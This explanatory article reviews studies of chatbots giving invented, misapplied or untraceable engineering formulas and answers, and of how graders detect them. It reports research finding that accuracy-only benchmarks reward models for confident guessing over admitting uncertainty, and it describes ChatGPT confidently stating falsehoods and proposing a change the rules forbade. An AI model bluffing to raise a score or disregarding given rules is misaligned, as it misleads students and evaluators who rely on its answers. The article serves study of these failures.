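# Invented rules, equations and untraceable answers from chatbots in engineering education: what assessments found

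## What counts as an invented rule, a misapplied concept or an untraceable answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to produce new text. When students ask chatbots engineering questions, the replies sometimes contain formulas that appear in no textbook, real formulas applied where they do not hold, or references that cannot be traced to a source. Engineers and researchers began looking for such failures soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

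In an early public test in February 2023, Geoff Brumfiel of the US radio network NPR had two rocket specialists read what ChatGPT wrote about the basics of their field (*We asked the new AI to do some simple rocket science*, 2023). Tiera Fletcher, a professional rocket scientist, accepted part of its description of the rocket equation, which gives a rocket's gain in speed from the speed of its exhaust and the ratio of its mass before and after the burn. Fletcher rejected the equation itself because too many variables were missing. Paulo Lozano of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reviewed about half a dozen results and called them a fail. ChatGPT also got the thrust-to-weight ratio wrong, a basic measure of whether a rocket can fly, and wrote several versions of the rocket equation, some better than others. OpenAI announced an upgrade that same week. NPR tried it briefly and still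 found errors in important equations.

Brumfiel did not score the answers, and a handful of prompts is too few to estimate an error rate. But the episode shows why the kind of error matters. Fletcher complained that ChatGPT had written the rocket equation incorrectly. Anyone with a textbook could have corrected that mistake because the equation exists, whereas a made-up design rule has no correct version to compare it with.

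### How a plausible formula arises without a source

In the first stage of its training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. To answer a question, it computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces formulas the same way it produces sentences, and it looks nothing up unless the developer has connected it to a search tool or a document.

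Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out which errors to expect from this process. They compared writing valid text with an easier task, sorting texts into valid and invalid. Their test set for the sorting task is half valid text and half random errors, and the model "votes" valid when it gives a text more than a threshold probability. They then proved that

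error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and invalid texts and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training data. The last two terms are usually small. Where a model cannot tell valid from invalid, it will therefore also write invalid text, even if every sentence it learned from was true. For arbitrary facts the bound becomes concrete: if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Spelling follows regular patterns, so models rarely misspell.

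Engineering formulas probably combine regular patterns with particular facts. The standard formulas for a beam under a point load mostly have the same form, load times length divided by a number, which is as regular as spelling. The number that goes with each type of support is a particular fact. A model that has learned the form but not the number will still write something that looks like a beam formula. By the same reasoning, models should make few errors in formulas that every statics text repeats, and more in a rarely quoted clause or a single manufacturer's datasheet. Kalai and colleagues used birthdays and dissertation titles as examples, so this extension of their argument to engineering formulas still needs testing.

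Later stages of training are supposed to remove such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring works against this. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's summary of the research, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

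They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, and the two models would score −51 and −4 per hundred questions, which reverses their order.

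In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 questions twice and withheld its answer when the two attempts disagreed. This reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer competing on accuracy would have had a reason to leave the safeguard out. The argument fits missing facts better than misused ones, because a model that picks the wrong beam formula may not be uncertain about it.

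### The kinds of failure, shown on one beam

A simply supported beam rests on a support at each end and can turn freely there. Suppose the span L is 4 m and a load P of 10 kN acts at the centre. By symmetry, each support pushes up with P/2 = 5 kN. In either half of the beam, the support force acts L/2 = 2 m from the middle, so the bending moment at the middle is 5 × 2 = 10 kN·m. In symbols this is P/2 × L/2 = PL/4, the largest moment anywhere in the beam.

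A chatbot could go wrong on this problem in several ways. The answers below are made up for illustration.

- Invented rule or equation: a formula, clause or design rule presented as established that no accepted source contains and no valid derivation yields. The chatbot announces a "relief factor" for steel beams and answers 0.9PL/4 = 9 kN·m. Equilibrium takes no account of the material, so no such factor can exist.
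- Misstated rule: a real rule given wrongly, for example with a wrong exponent, coefficient or limit. The chatbot writes PL²/4 and gets 40.
- Misapplied rule: a real rule, correctly stated, used where its conditions do not hold. The chatbot uses PL/8 and answers 5 kN·m. That formula is right for a beam with both ends fixed so that they cannot turn.
- Calculation slip: an arithmetic or algebraic error in an otherwise sound solution. The chatbot writes PL/4, then 40/4 = 12.
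- Untraceable answer: an answer whose claimed or implied source nobody can find, or whose source does not say what the answer says. The chatbot gives the correct 10 kN·m and attributes it to a clause that does not exist.

Misreading a diagram is also a separate fault. If the problem were given as a drawing and the model misread the span as 5 m, it would get the wrong answer, 12.5 kN·m, even with the right rule and correct arithmetic.

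The misapplied rule is the main concern here because an engineer who sized the beam for 5 kN·m would have allowed for only half the moment it has to carry. PL/8 is correct for a simply supported beam when the same 10 kN is spread evenly along it, so a grader needs to see the working to tell whether a bare "PL/8" came from confusing the supports, confusing the loads or misremembering a coefficient.

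### What a grader can check

Four checks are open to a grader, and each of them misses something. The table applies them to the answers above.

| Answer | Units | Limiting cases (P or L goes to zero) | Independent derivation | Source look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9PL/4, invented | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| PL²/4, misstated | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| PL/8, misapplied | passes | passes | fails | fails only if the grader reads the conditions |
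| 40/4 = 12, slip | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| 10 kN·m from a non-existent clause, untraceable | passes | passes | passes | fails |

A units check takes seconds and rules out PL²/4 as a moment, because a moment is a force times a length. But it can't catch an error in the 4, the 8 or the 0.9, because these are pure numbers.

To check a formula with a limiting case, the grader takes some quantity to an extreme where the answer is obvious. With no load there is no moment, and PL/8 correctly gives zero. The check can catch more errors when the formula has more variables. A load at distance a from one support and b from the other produces a moment of Pab/L. If a chatbot gave PL/4 for a load anywhere on the span, the grader could move the load over a support, where it causes no bending, and see that the formula fails. Limiting cases can also expose PL/8, but the grader has to think of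 loosening the fixed ends until they are free, which raises the moment at the centre from PL/8 to PL/4.

Independent derivation means solving the problem by another route and comparing results. It catches any error that changes the number, as when an equilibrium calculation shows that PL/8 is wrong. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, used it to check their own answer key, requiring two separate methods to agree to one part in a million on every graded answer. The method is laborious and needs someone who can do the derivation. It also misses a false formula that happens to give the right number. It is little help with rules set by convention, such as a safety factor in a building code, because a committee chose them and they can't be derived from mechanics.

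For those, the grader has to look up the source and check that the formula fits the problem. Standard tables of beam formulas list PL/8, for example, but for a beam with fixed ends. Graders easily skip this check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts judged a model's answers to questions about scholarly articles and rarely noticed invented citation details. One noticed by chance, on seeing an error in their own name. With a checklist that named this type of error, five of the experts found such cases. A favourable expert rating is therefore weak evidence that the sources are accurate, unless the raters were told to check them.

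### How studies grade answers

The simplest method is to measure final-answer accuracy, the share of problems whose final result matches an answer key, whatever the reasoning. This takes little work and anyone can repeat it, but it gives full marks when a wrong rule happens to produce the right result and none when a sound derivation has a slip in the last line. Keys can also be wrong. Yang and Wang point to an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of difficult questions, that revised almost half of its items. Some studies also check for milestones, which are intermediate quantities that the reference solution computes and a grader can look for in the response. In the beam example, the 5 kN support force would be a milestone.

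*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics that divide the credit for 101 design tasks among 473 requirements, scored by scripts and engineering simulators. The scripts test whether a design works and do not assess the model's explanation. The researchers read responses for types of error only where the design had failed, so they would have missed an invented equation behind a working design.

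In expert rating, a specialist reads the whole response and can recognise a misapplied rule. In *Using Large Language Models for Solving Thermodynamic Problems* (2025), the experts who marked the solutions also sorted the lost marks, in half-point steps, by cause, such as wrong assumptions, wrong equations, inconsistent signs and numerical errors. Such ratings depend on the rater's knowledge and patience, so it helps when several people rate the same answer and the study reports how often they agreed.

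An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. It can grade thousands of responses, but it can also mark a wrong solution correct (false acceptance) or a correct one wrong (false rejection). Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders occasionally mark a bluff as correct. In *TPS-CalcBench* (2026), a test on heat-shield calculations for hypersonic vehicles, a length limit cut off many of the judge's replies, which left the list of errors empty even for answers with low scores.

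Any of these methods can be combined with repeated trials, in which the model answers the same question several times. Guo and colleagues ran each task three times and divided the number of tasks a model passed every time by the number it passed at least once. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.62 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.20, so a single run of the weaker model would have been a poor guide to the next. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reworded the questions instead. If the model answers any version correctly, it has the knowledge but uses it inconsistently. If it answers none correctly, the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible. About ten rewordings were enough for a fairly stable result. A model can also be consistently wrong, for example by answering PL/8 ten times out of ten.

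How to interpret an invented clause or equation also depends on whether the model was given the real one. In a closed-book test, the model answers from its training alone. In an open-book test, it also has the relevant document or equations, sometimes through retrieval, in which a program finds passages of the document and passes them to the model.

### Why rates of hallucination do not compare

Hallucination here means a confident statement by a model that is false or unsupported. Researchers define it differently. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Most of the papers reported a single error rate. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the first authors; 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own paper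 had done so.

How many hallucinations the beam solution contains depends on the definition. The prompt in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model mark every factual, logical or calculation error in a solution, so both PL/8 and the slip 40/4 = 12 would count. Guo and colleagues use "hallucination" only for fabricated content, such as equations, parameters or designs without support in the task or the field. PL/8 would most likely go in their separate category for textbook patterns that a model applies without adapting them. The error list in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, has an entry for a formula used outside its validity domain, which describes PL/8 exactly and does not mention hallucination.

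Guo and colleagues put hallucination at 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These are shares of the error labels that people gave to failed designs, and one design could get several labels. *TPS-CalcBench* has a similar figure, about 14%, for fabricated physical laws and constants and related errors, but this is a share of the errors that an LLM judge listed before its replies reached their length limit. The figures are therefore not directly comparable, and none of them is the percentage of answers that contain an invented rule.

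## Expert ratings of ChatGPT on science, design and manufacturing questions

In the first months after ChatGPT's release, researchers mostly tested it on single subjects, such as medicine, law or first-year mechanics. To test it more broadly, a team from Delft University of Technology and RWTH Aachen University asked people who teach science and engineering to supply questions and judge ChatGPT's answers.

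For *Empirical assessment of ChatGPT's answering capabilities in natural science and engineering*, Schulze Balhorn, Weber and colleagues (2024) emailed 900 Delft staff members and asked each for one question that a Bachelor student should find easy, one at Master level and one open research question. The 198 participants, nearly 90% of them assistant, associate or full professors, supplied 594 questions. They came from five faculties: aerospace engineering; applied sciences; civil engineering and geosciences; electrical engineering, mathematics and computer science; and mechanical, materials and maritime engineering.

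A program put each question to ChatGPT in a new chat, so that earlier questions could not affect the reply, and saved the first answer. The versions dated from December 2022 to February 2023 and ran on the model GPT-3.5. Participants then received the answers to their own three questions and marked each on nine criteria, from 1 to 5 or "not applicable":

- Basic skills: the format of the answer and the level of English.
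- Scientific skills: how closely the answer relates to the question, its completeness, its scientific correctness and its reasoning.
- Skills beyond scientific knowledge: a critical attitude to its own results, the likely impact of acting on the answer, and awareness of that impact.

Almost every mark had its own description. For scientific correctness, 1 meant completely incorrect, 2 mostly incorrect, 3 partly correct, 4 mostly correct and 5 completely correct.

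| | Bachelor | Master | Open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific correctness, average | 3.76 | 3.35 | 3.43 |
| Completeness, average | 3.51 | 2.93 | 2.85 |
| Answers marked "completely incorrect" | 10 | 15 | 12 |

Scores fell as the questions got harder, except that answers to research questions scored slightly higher on correctness than answers to Master-level questions. This may be because research questions are still open, so an answer that summarizes known approaches contains little that a specialist can call false. Eleven participants complained about answers like that, in which ChatGPT listed established facts without interpreting them.

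The scores varied more with the skill being rated. The level of English averaged 4.17, and at Bachelor level the answers scored 4.46 for relating to the question. Critical attitude scored lowest, at 2.11, but that figure is less reliable because participants marked about half of the ratings in its group "not applicable", and most questions did not ask for critical reflection. Schulze Balhorn and colleagues, who first posted the study as a preprint in 2023, found that academic level and type of skill had statistically significant effects on the scores, but faculty did not. Judging by the degrees of freedom they report, only 106 of the 198 participants rated enough criteria to be included in this test.

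### What an expert's rating can detect

The participants had written the questions themselves, so they were well placed to notice when ChatGPT misapplied a real concept. One wrote that an answer could have come from a student who did not fully understand when to use model predictive control, a method for steering machines and industrial processes, instead of another technique. Another noticed that ChatGPT's false explanation of why quantum computers are fast was a misleading claim that often appears online. ChatGPT had probably repeated that claim from its training text rather than invented it. Checking units would not have caught either mistake.

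An answer with a made-up formula and an answer with a misapplied one can both get a 2, so the mark doesn't show which error ChatGPT made. Experts might also mark the same error differently. Suppose ChatGPT had explained the simply supported beam from the previous section well but given the largest moment as PL/8, half the true value. One expert might give the answer a 4 because only a coefficient is wrong, while another might give it a 1 because an engineer could rely on that number.

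Only one person marked each answer, so it is impossible to tell how often two Delft experts would have disagreed in this way. The researchers did report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely marks on related criteria rise and fall together. It usually lies between 0 and 1, and 0.7 is a common threshold for consistency. For the four scientific criteria it was between 0.81 and 0.89. But alpha compares marks given by the same person, and it would also rise if someone liked an answer and marked it up on every criterion.

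Participants also wrote 355 comments. They complained of too little detail in 91, called an answer incorrect in 28 and correct in 24. The researchers did not sort the incorrect answers by type of error, so the study gives no count of invented equations. They published the answers and comments, so someone else could still do this.

Participants marked 37 answers, about 6% of the total, as completely incorrect, yet Schulze Balhorn and colleagues found no reply in which ChatGPT said that it did not know. Some answers were dangerous because of what they left out. One participant noted that an answer did not mention the harm radiation can do to people. Participants named safety as an area of impact for 18 answers. The average rating for the impact of acting on these answers was 2.39, where 2 means potentially harmful and 3 means harmless.

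All the participants knew that ChatGPT had written the answers, which may have made some of them stricter and others more generous. Their comments did not lean strongly either way, with 34 positive in tone, 34 negative and 287 neutral. The participants had no student answers to compare with ChatGPT's. *Perception, performance, and detectability of conversational artificial intelligence across 32 university courses* (2023) allows such a comparison because teachers at New York University Abu Dhabi supplied ten questions per course and three real student answers to each.

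An average mark also cannot be converted into a share of correct answers. Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) did measure that share in *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, and found that AI assistants could answer at least 65.8% of exam questions correctly across 50 technical and science courses. Both results are now dated. The Delft marks apply to a model from the winter of 2022–23, several generations older than the 2026 models that researchers have since tested on textbook problems.

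### GPT-4 as a design and manufacturing adviser

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. That summer, Makatura, Foshey and colleagues, based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tried it on the whole process of turning an idea into a finished object. *How Can Large Language Models Help Humans in Design And Manufacturing?* (2023) describes how they used GPT-4 to generate designs, vary them, prepare them for manufacture, predict their performance and optimise them.

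The researchers set the model a task, inspected its reply, pointed out mistakes and tried again. They printed many of the exchanges, so readers can see the actual formulas the model gave, which an average mark would not show. But the researchers chose the examples and decided when to stop, so their results do not give an error rate.

In one test, GPT-4 had to choose the best way to make four versions of a part, which differed in shape, material, precision and quantity. An expert approved its choice for three of them, but not its choice of injection moulding for the fourth, which was to be made of PTFE (Teflon).

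Injection moulding forces melted plastic into a closed mould, so the plastic has to flow. PTFE does not melt in the ordinary way; *Impact of sintering temperature and compression load on the crystallinity* (2025) explains that it becomes gel-like above about 327 °C. Manufacturers therefore usually press PTFE powder into shape and then sinter it, heating it until the particles fuse.

GPT-4 wrote that PTFE is commonly injection moulded, which is false. The mistake is closest to a misapplied rule, since the same advice would be reasonable for many other plastics. The wording shows no sign of the error, so only a reader who knows the material or looks it up would object.

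GPT-4 made a different kind of error when the researchers asked for particular products. It said one pair of shelf brackets could hold 1,000 pounds, when the real figure was 300. For a home carbonation system, it gave part numbers from the catalogue of McMaster-Carr, a hardware supplier, and all but one were wrong. It also listed propeller guards from a company that does not sell them. Anyone with the catalogue can check these untraceable answers in minutes.

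Makatura and colleagues found that GPT-4's equations were "almost always unreferenced", even when they were standard textbook formulas, which made them harder to check. To estimate the load a cabinet shelf can carry, GPT-4 used the "sagulator" formula, a common carpentry estimate. It probably misstated the formula, since its version gave strange results, and it could not produce a better one.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether a chair would bear a given load. It assumed that the chair was made of oak, divided a quarter of the load by the cross-section of one leg, and compared the resulting stress with the strength of the wood. It gave the stress as 94,692.2 pascals, but its formula gives 94,937.7, an error of about 0.3%.

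GPT-4 also made more serious errors in the chair analysis. It calculated the bending stress in the chair's back by dividing the load by the area of the whole back. That formula is real, but it gives the stress in a part that is squeezed or pulled evenly. Bending stress depends on the moment and the shape of the cross-section, and GPT-4 should have checked it at the joint between the back and the seat.

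GPT-4 also kept overlooking buckling, in which a slender leg bows sideways and collapses, unless the researchers mentioned it. In a made-up example, a wooden table leg is 1 cm square and 70 cm long, with a compressive strength of 40 megapascals and a stiffness of 10 gigapascals. By GPT-4's method, which considers only compressive stress, it can carry 4,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 400 kg. The standard buckling formula for a column free to turn at both ends is π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness, L the length and I a measure of the cross-section's resistance to bending. This gives a limit of about 170 newtons, or the weight of 17 kg. The stress calculation is correct, but the leg would buckle long before it was crushed.

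The clearest case of an invented rule came after a long conversation about a spoon's dimensions. The researchers asked GPT-4 for a function to calculate the spoon's breaking strength, and it wrote one that checked whether the dimensions fell within a standard range. This rule cannot be derived, and a limiting case disproves it, because a paper spoon of normal size would pass. GPT-4 gave an equation based on mechanics only when the researchers asked specifically about yielding, the point at which a material deforms permanently. The earlier discussion of dimensions had apparently influenced its first answer, so the same question in a new chat might have produced a better one.

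### An error that the researchers passed over

The printed conversations contain at least one wrong formula that Makatura and colleagues do not flag. They asked for the height of the centre of mass of a table with a round top and four round legs. GPT-4 answered with

z = (M_top × H/2 + 4 × M_leg × h/2) / M,

where H is the thickness of the top, h the length of the legs and M the total mass. This is the correct way to average the positions of several parts. But the top rests on the legs, so its centre is h + H/2 above the floor. The formula puts it at H/2, as though the top lay on the floor among the legs.

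The mistake is easy to see when the legs are very light. If they are 70 cm long and the top is 4 cm thick, nearly all the mass is in the top, so the centre of mass must be about 72 cm up. GPT-4's formula gives 2 cm. GPT-4 also lost a factor of one half when it then simplified the expression.

The researchers credited GPT-4 with providing a formula for the table's stability and commented only on its later attempts to minimise the formula. In a related conversation, GPT-4 advised making the legs as long as allowed to lower the centre of mass, but longer legs would raise it by lifting the top. The researchers wrote that GPT-4 was able to reason about the best solution, although their own later optimisation produced a table with the shortest legs possible.

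They were looking for mistakes and reported dozens, including GPT-4's repeated failure to find a chair's centre of gravity. They still missed an incorrect formula that had the right structure and units. A Delft professor marking an answer alone could have missed such an error just as easily.

### What GPT-4 got right

GPT-4 also did a good deal of useful work. Given the computer code for a metal disc, it correctly identified a corner too tight for the cutting tool and a wall too thin to machine. It also reported some problems that did not exist, but after correction it thickened the wall from 0.02 to 0.04 inches and adjusted the corner to suit the tool. Asked for a nut to use in salt water with no room for a wrench, it suggested stainless steel wing nuts, a suitable choice. After many exchanges, it wrote a working program for finite element analysis, a method that divides an object into small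 pieces to calculate the stresses throughout it.

The researchers built two of the designs, a wooden cabinet and a quadcopter (a small drone with four propellers). The quadcopter took off, hovered and landed. The researchers had corrected GPT-4 many times along the way. For example, its parts list for the quadcopter had four major errors among ten items, which they fixed before ordering.

The flight shows what GPT-4 could do when knowledgeable people checked its work. Makatura and colleagues concluded that experts would probably benefit most, because they can best judge whether an answer makes sense, and that beginners would need more help checking answers.

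### A manufacturing tutor scored by text similarity

Checking answers by hand takes time, so some researchers have looked for a score that a computer can calculate. Karimi Kenari, Bhumireddy and colleagues (2025), in *An NSF FMRG Supported Exploratory Study of Prompting Large Language Models*, used one to test the Manufacturing Adviser, a tutor built on ChatGPT. The tutor retrieves text from manufacturing documents, which it splits into 500-word pieces. The researchers had it answer 30 textbook questions, ranging from "What is casting?" to the effects of hot rolling on alloyed steel, each for a child, a teenager, a college student and an expert.

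They then measured the cosine similarity between each question and its answer. A program first turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The list can be treated as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and texts on similar subjects produce arrows that point in similar directions. For two arrows a and b, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

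cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A simplified version that only counts words shows why this cannot measure correctness. Suppose the question is "How does cooling rate affect the hardness of forged steel?" Without the small words, it has six terms: cooling, rate, affect, hardness, forged and steel. Here are three possible answers.

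| Answer | Terms shared with the question | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Faster cooling raises the hardness of forged steel." | 4 of 6 | 4/(√6 × √6) = 0.67 |
| "Faster cooling lowers the hardness of forged steel." | 4 of 6 | 4/(√6 × √6) = 0.67 |
| "Quenching makes the part harder." | 0 of 4 | 0 |

For ordinary carbon steel, the first answer is right and the second is wrong, but they get the same score. The third is also right, since quenching means rapid cooling, but it scores 0. Real embeddings would capture the link between quenching and cooling, and would probably give the first two answers slightly different scores. But the question doesn't indicate whether fast cooling makes steel harder or softer, so an answer's closeness to the question can't show whether it is right. An answer that only repeated the question would score 1, the maximum.

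The tutor's answers for experts scored highest, and those for children and teenagers scored lower. Karimi Kenari and colleagues attribute this to the simpler vocabulary of the answers for younger users. They are probably right, which would mean that the score mostly reflected word choice. They used the measure more sensibly to compare the answers with one another. The answers for children and for experts differed most from each other, as they should if the tutor adapts to its user.

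One researcher looked up answers to all 30 questions in textbooks and papers and judged the tutor's responses for correctness, relevance and level. The paper describes the responses as relevant to the questions but doesn't report how many were right or wrong, so readers cannot tell whether any contained a false rule.

### A dart launcher built to ChatGPT's instructions

In October 2023, Ege, Øvrebø and colleagues at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology tested ChatGPT's advice by building what it proposed (*Benchmarking AI design skills*, 2024). They gave six teams of two 48 hours to make a free-standing device that would fire a foam dart as far as possible. Each team could spend 300 Norwegian kroner (about 30 US dollars) and could not use power or compressed air from outside the device. Teams could test as often as they liked, but only one final shot counted.

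Five teams were made up of fifth-year mechanical engineering students. The sixth was two recent graduates who told ChatGPT, mostly running GPT-4, to make every decision, built what it described and reported the results. The other teams did not know this.

ChatGPT first proposed a launcher driven by compressed air. When its team reported a broken bicycle pump and a missing connector, it immediately switched to a spring. The spring bent outwards when the team compressed it. ChatGPT correctly identified this as buckling and proposed a tube to keep the spring straight. GPT-4 had missed buckling in the legs of the MIT chair, but here the builders had seen it happen and described it.

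The first successful shot went 5 m. Later versions reached 14 to 15 m and then stopped improving, but ChatGPT kept suggesting refinements until the organisers had the team ask for another concept. A launcher with elastic bands did no better, and the team returned to the spring design.

| Team | Source of power | Final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Students, team 3 | Compressed air | 37.66 m |
| ChatGPT | Spring | 14.8 m |
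| Students, team 2 | Spring | 8.07 m |
| Students, team 1 | Compressed air | 6.56 m |
| Students, team 4 | Elastic bands and a paper plane | 5.06 m |
| Students, team 5 | Slingshot made of balloons | 0.06 m |

Second place out of six was a good result for a 2023 model, but it was partly due to luck. Two competitive student designs failed in the final test, including one that had regularly fired more than 30 m in trials. In their fuller account, *ChatGPT as an inventor* (2025), Ege and colleagues say that the cold weather had affected the rubbery parts in two of the student designs. Each team had one shot, so the ranking could easily have been different on a warmer day.

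Doing well in a physical test is still much harder than getting a good rating. A confident explanation does not affect how far the dart flies, and an error in any part of the design can shorten the shot, even if an expert would have missed it on paper. Reliability also helps in the test, and the ChatGPT team's launcher had become more reliable through repeated trials.

But the 14.8 m distance does not show how good the reasoning behind the design was, because ChatGPT made mistakes that did not affect it. ChatGPT had its team fit an electric motor to pull out the firing pin, which they could have pulled by hand. It also suggested improving the aerodynamics of the dart, although the team had given it the rules, which forbade any change to the dart. The team members were embarrassed by some of what they had to build, and could not explain to the other teams that the ideas were not theirs. Other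 researchers have since tested how well models follow a long engineering rulebook when they are given the document.

The distance also doesn't show how much of the result was ChatGPT's work and how much was its builders'. ChatGPT's instructions were often vague, and at one point it told the builders to run ropes through pulleys it had never mentioned. Ege and colleagues classed 20 of the 97 exchanges as questions and clarifications, and the team needed 18 exchanges to get the first prototype ready to test. The builders had been told not to contribute ideas, but they were trained mechanical engineers, and they asked about things a beginner might not have known to ask about, such as how tightly two parts should fit together.

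## ChatGPT as a student in control and statics courses

Trained engineers built ChatGPT's dart launcher, but researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tried to keep the user's knowledge from affecting the result. In autumn 2024, they had ChatGPT take a whole undergraduate course in aerospace control systems, the study of how to keep machines such as aircraft on course by measuring what they do and correcting it.

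In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025) imitated a student who pastes each question into ChatGPT and submits the answer unchanged. They used the free version, as most students would. They call the model GPT-4, but it was probably GPT-4o, which OpenAI had opened to free users in May 2024.

The course had about 115 pieces of work, including 92 homework questions, two midterm exams, three programming projects with written reports, and a final exam. An online platform automatically marked the homework and part of the final. The written exam questions allowed partial credit. The researchers submitted the first complete answer ChatGPT gave, changed only its formatting, and ran each question three times.

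They entered the questions as screenshots, as text with simplified mathematical notation, or as text preceded by the lecture notes on the concepts being tested. They also tried follow-up prompts. For homework, these told ChatGPT whether the platform had marked its answer right or wrong, which human students could see too. The lecture notes gave the best results:

| Type of work | ChatGPT with lecture notes | Class average |
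|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

ChatGPT's overall mark and the class's were both a B. The two marks imply that homework counted for 20% of the course, exams for 50% and projects for 30%. ChatGPT's B depended heavily on this weighting. On homework and exams alone, it would have averaged 89.9% against the class's 86.7%. If projects had counted for 50% and exams for 30%, it would have scored 77% against the class's 84%.

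Picking the right lecture notes for each question also takes some effort and understanding. A very lazy student would probably send a screenshot and accept the first reply. That method scored about seven points lower on every type of homework question and about four points lower on the exams.

### Why the projects went worse

Most homework questions had one right answer, and ChatGPT did better on those that tested a single concept than on those that combined several. The automatically marked part of the final exam reused homework questions with new values, and most of its written questions were slightly altered midterm problems.

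In the projects, students had to make a controller and its code work together, then justify their design in a report. ChatGPT's code scored 58.5%. It did the basic job but was weak on integration, error handling and optimisation. Its reports scored 65.8%, describing methods and results fairly well but giving poor reasons for design choices. Lecture notes and follow-up prompts had raised these marks by at most three points.

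None of the marks measures how often ChatGPT invented rules, because the homework platform checked only final answers and the researchers did not sort the lost marks by cause.

### Terms the course never taught

In AlphaGalileo's press release *Using ChatGPT, students might pass a course, but with a cost* (2025), Puthumanaillam said that ChatGPT hallucinated even though it had all the course material it needed. For example, it used the term "quasi periodic oscillations", which never came up in the lectures or course materials.

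"Quasi-periodic oscillation" is a real term, however. It describes motion that never exactly repeats because it combines frequencies whose ratio is irrational, such as 1 and √2. ChatGPT would have misapplied the term if it used it for an ordinary oscillation that dies away, but the press release doesn't include the sentence, so it is impossible to tell whether it did.

The paper includes a longer sample from a report on a control moment gyroscope, a device that turns a spacecraft by tilting a spinning wheel. The controller was a linear quadratic regulator, which balances errors against control effort. ChatGPT suggested model predictive control as a better way to handle limits on the controls. The suggestion was sound, since the method is designed for such limits, but it went beyond the course.

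ChatGPT also made a more doubtful suggestion, which was to improve performance at large angles by using quaternions, which describe a rotation with four numbers. But a linear quadratic regulator relies on approximations such as replacing sin θ with θ, which is off by about 1% at 15° and about 21% at 60°. If these approximations caused the problem, quaternions alone would not fix it, and ChatGPT had misapplied a real concept.

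The sample also contains figures that the researchers labelled as hallucinated, including a settling time of 2.3 seconds and an overshoot of at most 4.2%. Overshoot is how far a system swings past its target. In the simplest textbook model it depends only on the damping ratio ζ:

overshoot = exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)).

An overshoot of 4.2% corresponds to a damping ratio (ζ) of about 0.71. Textbooks often recommend about 0.7, so the overshoot figure would look plausible to a grader whether or not it came from a simulation. Such figures are closer to untraceable answers than to invented rules. A grader can check them by running the submitted code.

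### A newer model, and a doubtful correction

In *Before Detection*, Eggleston and Rabb (2026) gave 21 control exam questions to ChatGPT-5.2 (December 2025) and to Microsoft's Copilot running the older GPT-4. They give no overall accuracy score but describe two problems in detail.

In one task, ChatGPT had to redraw a circuit in the Laplace domain, where engineers replace each component with an expression in a variable s so that differential equations become algebraic ones. Eggleston and Rabb estimated that the answers deserved 70–80%. They objected to unnecessary steps and to the capacitor term, which they said had s in the numerator. But a capacitor C has impedance 1/(sC), which for 10 millifarads is 1/(0.01s) = 100/s, and both printed solutions give this value. Judging by those solutions, the graders marked a correct term as wrong. They may have misread a fraction typed on one line or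 had other attempts in mind.

The other problem was to find the transfer function of a block diagram, a formula that relates a system's output to its input. Copilot's final answer was right, while ChatGPT reached a correct form but introduced errors as it continued. The instructor noted that solving the problem by hand would take less time than deciphering the replies.

### Beams and trusses

Statics deals with structures at rest and depends on very few rules. The forces on a body must add up to zero in every direction, and so must their moments about any point. Having so few rules makes it fairly easy to see where a chatbot's solution went wrong.

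Hope, Bracey and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of ChatGPT for Engineering Statics Analysis*, tested GPT-4o and o1-preview, a September 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. When they asked GPT-4o to calculate the force on a 4 kg mass without giving the acceleration, it correctly requested the acceleration. But over 100 simple calculations of force from mass and acceleration, its answers were off by an average of 13.7%. When told to use Python, it got every one right. The researchers kept that instruction for the rest of the study, which removed most opportunities for calculation errors.

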